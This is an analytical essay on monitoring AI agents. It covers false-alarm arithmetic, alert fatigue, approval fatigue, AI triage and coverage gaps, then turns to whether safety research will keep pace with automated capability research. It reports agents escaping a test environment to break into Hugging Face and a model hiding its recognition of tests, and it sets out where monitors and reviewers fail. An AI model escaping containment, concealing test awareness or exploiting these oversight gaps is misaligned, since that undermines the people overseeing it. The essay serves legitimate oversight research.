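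AI code review is more routine, at least at Anthropic. In the company's test on old code changes, its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. That would be a substantial gain, since the engineers who wrote the code and the checks in place at the time had missed those bugs.

But the test used changes that Anthropic already knew had gone wrong. The company does not say how many warnings the reviewer would have raised about changes that caused no trouble. An engineer who received ten mistaken comments for every correct one might well have dismissed some of the correct ones. A third is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of incidents this reviewer would have prevented.

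A monitor reviews what agents do while they work or soon afterward. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI companies use internally, and that the companies often build these monitors from their own models.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response: activation probes, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. An activation probe is a small program that looks for particular patterns in a model's internal activity, which takes far less computing than having another AI read the whole session. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that companies also use probes to stop people from misusing public models, but the systems it describes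 don't look for misaligned behavior by the model itself.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to mainly seek a full understanding of neural networks and now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may catch less. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into words, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Because the team built them and has reason to favor them, its caution deserves some weight.

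A monitor also has to be running. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor, if it had been on, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after the event, when it knew which activity mattered. An alert would have helped only if the security team had recognized it as serious and stopped the agents in time.

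### Why rare misconduct produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 sessions, and in 10 of them an agent does something seriously wrong, such as sending a password to an outside server. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the good ones would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

Checking the 1,009 alarms at ten minutes each takes about 168 hours, or nearly 19 hours for every real case. If the company runs that many sessions every day, it needs 21 people to check alarms for eight hours a day.

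Bayes' rule gives the same result for any combination of rates:

share of alarms that are real = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 0.01% of sessions are bad (b = 0.0001), and the monitor catches 90% of them (c = 0.9) but also flags 1% of good sessions by mistake (f = 0.01). Then only 0.9% of flagged sessions are bad. In 100,000 sessions, the monitor would flag 9 of the 10 bad ones and about 1,000 good ones, so catching the tenth would raise that share only to 1%.

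For half the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator have to be equal, so f = b × c ÷ (1 − b), or about 0.009%. That is one false alarm for every 11,110 good sessions, or 1/111 of the earlier rate. People would then have 18 alarms to check, which would take three hours. To meet Google's limit of 10% unwelcome warnings, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in all 99,990 good sessions.

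The same monitor could look excellent in a laboratory. If researchers test it on 100,000 sessions and half of them are bad, it catches 45,000 and raises 500 false alarms, so 99% of its alarms are real. Only the mix of sessions has changed, so a company that wants to know how useful a monitor will be has to measure false alarms on a large sample of its own everyday traffic. A trial on 1,000 ordinary sessions can't distinguish a false alarm rate of 0.009% from one of 0.1%, because the monitor would probably raise no more than a few alarms in either case.

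Precision also depends on what the company wants to find. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes ordinary mistakes, along with unauthorized actions, among the things monitors may need to detect. If 1% of sessions contained such a mistake, the same rates would give 900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so nearly half would be real. But a security team that cared only about stolen passwords would still get mostly false alarms. curl's maintainers had a similar experience with Anthropic's scanner, which mostly found real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities.

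The rates of agent misbehavior and false alarms are much less certain than this arithmetic suggests. AISI writes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. The calculation also treats false alarms as independent, when many may share a cause. For example, a legitimate nightly backup job that copies password files could set off the monitor hundreds of times, and one correction would remove all of those alarms.

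### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with too many alarms for decades. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that 85% to 99% of the alarms from equipment such as heart monitors needed no clinical action. Staff sometimes turned the volume down or switched alarms off. Over three and a half years, the commission had received reports of 80 deaths related to alarms.

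Prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs, has a similar problem. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were presumably right, since a doctor may already know that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without harm. But a doctor who overrides nearly every alert can easily override an important one.

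The number of alerts alone seems to affect how people respond to them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017). Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. However, clinicians' response to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the months. This is encouraging for designers of monitors, because it suggests that people don't inevitably tire of an alarm if it seldom repeats and there are few others.

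People may also miss rare problems when they do look. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything get used to ending their searches early.

About 1% of the alarms in the earlier example are real. If reviewers missed 30% of the real ones, they would recognize about 6 of the 9, so the company would learn of about 6 of its 10 bad sessions even though someone had checked every alarm. Reviewers of AI systems might do better or worse than the volunteers, because reading the record of an agent's work is different from glancing at a picture. But the company can't assume that reviewers will judge every flagged session correctly.

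### Permission requests

Coding agents can also ask for permission before they act, as Claude Code does by default for actions such as running commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that users approved 93% of these requests, and cited approval fatigue as a reason to let an AI classifier make some of the decisions.

If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. The rate at which users approve harmful requests would be more informative, but someone would have to plant such requests to measure it.

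Many users eventually stop approving actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Some of the more experienced users may just have discovered the setting, since by default users must approve each action.

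Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were actively watching the agent and had moved from approving each step to stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and it would be a sensible way to work, because someone who follows the overall direction of a task may notice more than someone who approves dozens of steps one by one.

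The reasons for the interruptions make them weaker evidence about safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, users thought Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of the other common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to take over or had changed their minds about the task. Users were paying attention to whether the work was going well, which is different from checking whether the agent had opened a file it shouldn't have. They might not interrupt an agent that quietly did something dangerous while making good progress.

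People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. In data from Anthropic's other customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work. But an unnoticed mistake is probably also hardest to find later when the task is complex.

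### How one overload leads to two mistakes

Someone who needs ten minutes to check each alarm carefully can get through 48 of the 1,009 alarms in an eight-hour day, leaving 961 without a careful check. On average, they would find a real case on fewer than half of such days.

How reviewers respond to false alarms depends largely on whether the agent keeps working while it waits for them. If it continues unless someone objects, the easiest response is to leave the alarms unread, but if it stops until someone agrees, the easiest response is to agree, because each delay holds up work that is nearly always harmless. Parasuraman and Riley would call the unread alarms disuse and the automatic approvals misuse, but in both cases the agent carries on because reviewers do what takes the least effort.

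Experience then reinforces the habit of dismissing alarms. Someone who dismisses every alarm unread will be right 99% of the time, and will usually learn about the exceptions only after they have caused damage. People who read every alarm carefully will spend most of their day confirming that nothing is wrong, and their manager may reasonably question what they have achieved.

Third, people may trust the monitor when it raises no alarm. In the example, 99.99% of all sessions are good, compared with 99.999% of sessions without an alarm, so the absence of an alarm adds very little information about any single session. A company might still treat a month without a confirmed case as a sign that its agents are safe. Suppose there was one serious incident that month, and the monitor covered only half of the company's agents. Even if the monitor catches 90% of the incidents it sees, there is a 55%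 chance that it missed this one. The company would resemble the open-source developers who joined Google's fuzzing service and assumed that somebody was testing their code.

That is why monika_j and Hobbhahn want companies to show, among other things, that their monitors cover every setting where agents work inside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face happened where OpenAI's monitor wasn't running, so making the monitor more accurate would not have helped.

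### Fewer alarms for people to read

The most obvious remedy is to have another AI check the alarms first. Suppose an AI reviewer forwards 90% of the real cases and only 5% of the false alarms, and a second reviewer filters the forwarded alarms at the same rates.

| | Real cases | False alarms | Share that are real | Time for people to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI triage | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
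| One AI reviewer | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 9.7 hours |
| Two AI reviewers | 7.3 | 2.5 | 74% | 1.6 hours |

Human review now takes less than two hours instead of more than four weeks, but the whole system catches about 7 of the 10 bad sessions instead of 9. A company with unlimited reviewers would be worse off with this arrangement, but a company with a single reviewer who had time for 48 alarms would be much better off. OpenAI's layers look like a version of this arrangement, since each gives the company another chance to sort the cases before a person has to respond.

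The table's figures depend on the reviewers making different mistakes from the monitor and from each other, which is doubtful if the company builds them all from one model. If the first reviewer let through half of the false alarms instead of 5%, people would still have 85 hours of work. Combining different kinds of evidence should help, because an activation probe and a model that reads the agent's actions are less likely to be wrong about the same sessions than two copies of that model.

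Ranking alarms by severity also helps, provided the ranking is good. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked permission only for those would ask once every 125 actions, on average. People would then have time to think about each request. But Claude made this estimate, often without seeing what came before or after an action. Claude also tended to overrate the severity of the software vulnerabilities it found, and a ranking that marks nearly everything as urgent doesn't save reviewers any time.

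Some companies check random samples, which works well for common problems. If agents exaggerate their results in 5% of sessions, a reviewer who reads 200 sessions will find about ten examples. But random sampling is poor at finding rare misconduct. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions, about as much work as checking all the alarms, would have less than a 10% chance of finding any of the 10 bad ones. Finding none would also prove little, because a sample of that size could plausibly miss every bad session even if there were 300 of them (0.3%).

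Users' reactions can also suggest where to look for problems. OpenAI describes a method in which reasoning models read real conversations and look for small signs that a user wasn't well served, even if the user didn't notice. This should find more problems than reading conversations at random. It will work better for detecting unhelpful or misleading answers than for detecting harmful actions an agent took out of the user's sight.

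All of these remedies depend on measuring at least the monitor's precision and how much misconduct it misses. To measure precision, people can check a random sample of alarms and count how many are real, though with a precision near 1% they would have to check several hundred to get a useful estimate. To measure how much the monitor misses, the company needs sessions it already knows are bad. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Tests on known examples may overstate the monitor's performance if real misconduct looks different, but without them the company may not be able to tell whether a monitor raises few alarms because there is little misconduct or because it is broken.

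A button like Google's "Not useful" could keep the measurement up to date. Reviewers could mark each alarm as real, false or too unclear to judge, and the team that runs the monitor would have to fix any check with a poor record. The team might still have to keep a noisy check for the most dangerous behavior, as Facebook did with its security analyzer, and hire people or add AI triage to handle the alarms.

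Companies may be reluctant to publish an embarrassing false alarm rate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes oversight of the company's agents among the three things it measures for the public, and Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. monika_j and Hobbhahn report that OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot of a similar arrangement. Evaluators with this access could test the staff as well as the monitor by planting a realistic session in which an agent misbehaves among the ordinary ones, without telling the staff on duty, and recording how long someone takes to stop the agent.

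## Will safety work speed up as much as capability research?

Safety researchers could double their speed and still fall further behind if capability research speeds up more. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith says he is most scared of scenarios in which AI labor massively accelerates capability research while safety work still depends on slow, scarce people. Others think safety work will keep pace, or even gain more from AI than capability research does.

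### Why people disagree

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) predicts that safety work will lag behind capability research. One reason, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also mentions, is that safety is harder to measure than capability, and capability researchers can train agents directly on their scores. Alignment researchers also face questions with no counterpart in capability research, such as what an AI should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

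*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a related reason. Mainstream AI researchers show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. One success can be enough to show that a model can solve a problem. But if a model behaves well in 3,000 random trials, a researcher can be only 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000. The same confidence in a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million trials.

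AI makes it easier to run many trials, but they are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's internal activity showed signs of recognizing a test in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

Safety work may keep pace with capability research because both groups use the same tools. In the discussion of *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, one participant imagines a company that spends 5% of its resources on alignment and still does so once it has human-level AI. As AI improves, the same 5% would produce more and better research, just when alignment becomes harder and more important.

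The same participant suggests that safety research could even gain more from AI than capability research does. AI mainly adds labor, which safety research seems to be short of, while capability research also needs enormous amounts of computing power. Theory alone might solve some alignment problems. Alignment might also have a lasting solution, whereas capability researchers have to keep finding better algorithms.

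Another participant offers a counterexample from Anthropic, where interpretability researchers had tried to list the "features" of Claude 3 Sonnet, the concepts it represents internally. They wrote that finding all of them would take much more computing power than training the model did. So the advantage depends on the kind of safety research, and is larger for theorists than for people who study large models.

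### How far capability developers have got

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic's system for attributing code has gaps. The company's leaders have put it at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

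Anthropic's engineers were also adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that doesn't mean they made eight times as much progress. Some of the new code is for work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were presumably useful, but Anthropic had not considered them worth four years of an engineer's time. Engineers also have to review what Claude writes and decide what to build next, and writing code eight times faster doesn't speed up either task by as much. Anthropic's research staff estimated their own gain at only about four times.

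These figures cover the whole company, including its safety teams, so they don't show that capability researchers are ahead. Leike gives a similar account of Anthropic's alignment research, saying that Claude writes almost all the code. Capability and safety researchers probably differ more in what happens after the code runs.

Anthropic has some evidence that AI is getting better at deciding what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done. A judge that knew how each session turned out preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If this judgment keeps improving, both safety and capability researchers should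 benefit, but capability researchers will usually find out sooner whether a suggestion was good.

### Ten research areas and seven factors

One forecaster spent about a week estimating which areas of AI research, five in safety and five in capabilities, would be the first to go ten times faster because of AI. The forecaster and three chatbots rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 the most favorable to automation. The forecaster then combined the ratings, giving the chatbots' less weight, and took a weighted average of the seven factors.

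Capability research had a higher average than safety research, 6.45 compared with 5.21. The next table averages the ratings for each group and shows how much each factor adds to the 1.24 gap.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability | Effect on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Low need for computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Routine work rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
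| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentives | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |

The last column is the difference between the two ratings, multiplied by the factor's weight and divided by 8.6, the sum of the weights. For feedback, that is (7.50 − 3.43) × 2.5 ÷ 8.6 = 1.18.

Feedback therefore accounts for nearly the whole gap, and safety work's low need for computing power offsets most of it. If the forecaster had left feedback out, the gap would have been only 0.08. With feedback included, computing power would need a weight of about 5.4 instead of 2.5 to produce a tie. People who expect safety to lag and people who expect it to gain more may thus agree about nearly everything except the relative importance of these two factors, which nobody has measured.

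The scores for safety and capability research also overlap a lot. The two highest went to agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent (7.35), and to making training and use of models more efficient (7.09). But tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93), AI control, which means preventing harm even from a misaligned AI (5.78), and interpretability (5.53) all scored higher than the search for better pre-training algorithms, which got 5.37 because it needs so much computing power. Alignment theory came last with 4.04. The forecaster seems to have made the ratings before AI began proving famous theorems, so that score may be too low for theorists who already know what they want to prove.

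Readers raised several objections. One at first thought that the risk of scheming decided the result, and objected that future AI systems might not scheme at all. The forecaster replied that they had halved that factor's weight because of this uncertainty, and that removing the factor wouldn't change the conclusion. That is correct, since the gap would still be 0.94.

The same reader also objected that once AI can do most tasks that take a week, capability researchers will need very long tests to find out whether a change has made it better. They will have to speed up those tests or find a quick substitute. Safety researchers already depend on substitutes. The forecaster deferred on this but asked whether it applied to all capability research. The reader said it didn't apply to efficiency work, where the model's abilities stay the same, or to pre-training, where how well a model predicts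 text is already a good, quick measure. The reader also decided that the problem belonged under feedback quality, not task length.

That makes the objection stronger, because feedback has a much larger weight. If feedback in the other three capability areas became as poor as the safety average, the overall gap would roughly halve, from 1.24 to about 0.62, and capability research would still be ahead.

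Another reader suggested that some research benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. A thousand examples of an AI inserting a back door into a program can help researchers improve a monitor, even if none would fool an expert. The forecaster agreed and thought such work would help with AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities as well as data generation, but didn't include this benefit in the calculation.

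All these ratings are informed guesses, and a score of 6.45 doesn't translate into a date or a speed. The forecast is most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

### How checking limits the speedup

The effect of poor feedback is easier to see in a simple model of a research project. Let *f* be the share of the work that AI takes over, *s* how many times faster it does that work, and *c* the time people spend checking it, as a fraction of the time they would have needed to do it themselves. Then:

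speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s + f × c)

The length of a partly automated project is the sum of the time people spend on the remaining work, the time the AI takes and the time spent checking the AI's work. In an invented example, AI takes over 80% of the work in each of two projects and does that part ten times faster. In the capability project, people can judge most results by a score, so checking takes only 5% of the time the automated part originally took. The project takes 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.32 times as long as before, a speedup of about 3.1. In the safety project, people have to examine how the AI designed and interpreted each experiment, so checking takes 40% of the time the automated part originally took. The total is 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.6, a speedup of about 1.7.

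Better AI doesn't close this gap by itself:

| | Checking takes 5% | Checking takes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 80% of the work, 10 times faster | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| AI does 80% of the work instantly | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| AI does all of the work, 10 times faster | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| AI does all of the work instantly | 20 | 2.5 |

Even if the AI does its work instantly, the safety team can reach 3.1 only by spending less time on checking. Anthropic makes the same general point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace.

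A safety team could also stop checking, which would raise its speedup from 1.7 to 3.6. It would then look as productive as the capability team but have no protection against the undetected errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

The temptation could become strong if agents write as much as Lermen estimates they might. Ten thousand agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that. Capability researchers would have just as much text, but they could ignore most of it and look at the agents' scores.

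Some safety researchers can do this too. Wen and colleagues verified their agents' methods in much less time than they would have needed to invent them, so their *c* was probably low. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and add that people have to adjust the benchmarks as models improve. So a safety team with a good benchmark may speed up about as much as a capability team, while colleagues who have to interpret the team's results speed up less.

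The formula also shows how safety research could speed up more than capability research. Suppose a capability project spends 40% of its time waiting for large training runs that AI can't shorten. AI can take over at most 60% of the project, so the speedup is 2.0 even with checking at 5%. A safety project that uses small models might hand over 80% of its work to AI. If its researchers could reduce checking to 20%, their speedup would be 2.3, but with checking at 40%, it would be only 1.7. Low computing needs therefore help most when the results are also fairly easy to check.

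### What a year's delay costs

So far both teams have had the same AI. If safety researchers adopt new tools later, they lose more.

According to Anthropic, the length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later, after three doublings, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. The models succeed only half the time on tasks of these lengths, but the trend is similar for tasks on which they succeed 80% of the time.

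If the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every four months, the newest agents can handle tasks 2<sup>m/4</sup> times as long as agents from *m* months earlier. A team three months behind has agents that can handle tasks about 60% as long as the newest agents can. A team a year behind is limited to tasks one-eighth as long, or about three-tenths as long under the earlier trend of doubling every seven months.

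An eightfold difference in the length of tasks agents can do makes a smaller difference in research speed. In the formula, a team with year-old agents might hand over half of its work and have it done four times faster. With checking at 5%, its speedup would be about 1.5, compared with 3.1 for a team with the newest agents. A team that used no agents for a year would do one year's work, while the team with the newest agents would do 3.1 years' worth at the old pace. If the first team then adopted agents and matched the second team's speed, it would stay 2.1 years' worth of work behind.

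Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar point with an example he calls quite optimistic. He supposes that AI makes researchers 3 times as productive for one year and 10 times as productive the next. Safety teams might lose half the benefit to delays in setting up the new tools, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up their work. He estimates that they would gain about six extra years' worth of research.

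It isn't clear that safety researchers adopt AI late, and those at the leading companies seem to adopt it quickly. The arithmetic matters more for people who can't get the newest models or can't afford to run them.

### Incentives, access and staff

Companies have a strong commercial reason to automate capability research, and the forecaster rated their incentives at 9.1 for capability and 4.0 for safety. A participant in the discussion of *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* suspects companies might give alignment computing power only when misalignment visibly interferes with capabilities progress. Under that policy, companies would address a problem that annoyed customers but might ignore a hidden objective that didn't affect sales.

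Another participant is more optimistic because customers want reliable AI. A company can make money by finding better ways to supervise AI and by stopping prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take control of an agent. Much of the training that makes a product pleasant to use also overlaps with alignment research. So commercial incentives may support a lot of safety work, though probably less of the work on rare or distant dangers.

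Safety researchers inside the companies at least have the newest models. According to a second-hand account in David Demitri Africa's notes, Anthropic staff try to have AI do as much of their jobs as possible and report its limits to the teams that train the models. One group was spending millions more on computing for safety research. The notes also mention early plans to automate projects at LASR and FAR, two smaller research groups outside the big companies. Informal notes are weak evidence, but groups without a company's computing budget could plausibly be behind.

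Staff may be an even tighter limit, since a company can start another thousand agents in an afternoon but may need months to hire and train the people who decide what their results mean. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, argues that alignment research will not speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable, because useful automation depends on institutions that take time to build. The opposite assumption is common, and some forecasters who share it expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's experience with vulnerability reports supports the paper's argument, since its models found bugs much faster than people could confirm and fix them.

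### Building the pipelines early

Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, wants safety researchers to prepare before the best agents arrive. He thinks AI can already do a lot to automate processes that people have designed, but he is much more skeptical that it can automate research itself, including coming up with the ideas.

His ideal is a pipeline that produces better safety results as soon as someone plugs in a new model, much as an AI code editor improves when a better model comes out. For monitoring, agents could build thousands of simulated workplaces in which an AI is tempted to misbehave. The tasks would be complex, but misbehavior would be easy to check for afterward, for example by searching a file for particular text. Developers could then train monitors against increasingly devious agents, and spending more on computing should produce better monitors.

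This would reduce the adoption delay and the checking time. Hobbhahn also suggests that people write detailed research proposals now, so that agents have well-defined projects to work on later, and develop measurements that are hard for agents to game. The measurements are probably the most valuable part, because so much of the forecaster's gap comes from feedback.

He expects that AI as good as the top human researchers will make nearly all of this preparation obsolete. He still considers it worthwhile if it keeps safety work a few months ahead until then. But some projects are better postponed. Suppose a large programming project would take seven months if started now, but two months with the agents available six months from now. A team that spent those six months on smaller projects would finish the large one only a month later than if it had started immediately, and would have the smaller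 projects done too.

The forecaster recommends similar preparation but warns that some of the tools could also speed up capability research. Tests for deception are unlikely to help capability researchers much, but a general system for running experiments could be as useful to them as to safety researchers.

### Early access and reserved computing power

A company could also let its safety researchers use each new model before anyone else. The forecaster suggests giving them a month before the company uses the model to improve capabilities. At the current rate of progress, a month's head start would give safety researchers agents that can handle tasks about 19% longer than the capability teams' agents can. That is a small advantage, but the researchers could also spend the month studying the new model itself, before capability teams began to rely on it.

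The US government has adopted a form of early access for cybersecurity. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an order in June encouraged developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. Project Glasswing showed that defenders also need enough staff to use a head start. The order doesn't give alignment researchers early access.

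Reserved computing power would help researchers whose experiments need large models, and it would protect them when capability teams wanted the same machines. But how much it helps depends heavily on how the promise is worded. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by 2023. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If OpenAI's grew at that rate, it would be more than 100 times as large after four years, and the promised amount would be less than 0.2% of the total. A promise of 20% of whatever the company has each year would keep up with growth but become far more expensive.

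Safety work could also catch up if capability research slowed down. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one company would accomplish much less. No system yet exists to verify such a pause, so safety researchers can't count on the extra time.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of checks:

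- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The wording is weaker for the board committees, which the companies "will aim to" convene by that date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's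 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord may help most by making specific people responsible for acting on problems. Facebook's security engineers dealt with long lists of warnings because that was their job, while app developers had ignored similar lists. An internal team that must report unresolved problems to the board has a similar reason to follow up on them, even when this delays a product.

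But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also don't mention computing power for alignment research or early access to new models. An auditor with a few employees and last year's AI would have little chance of checking the work of thousands of current agents, so it would probably have to rely on summaries written by the company's own AI.
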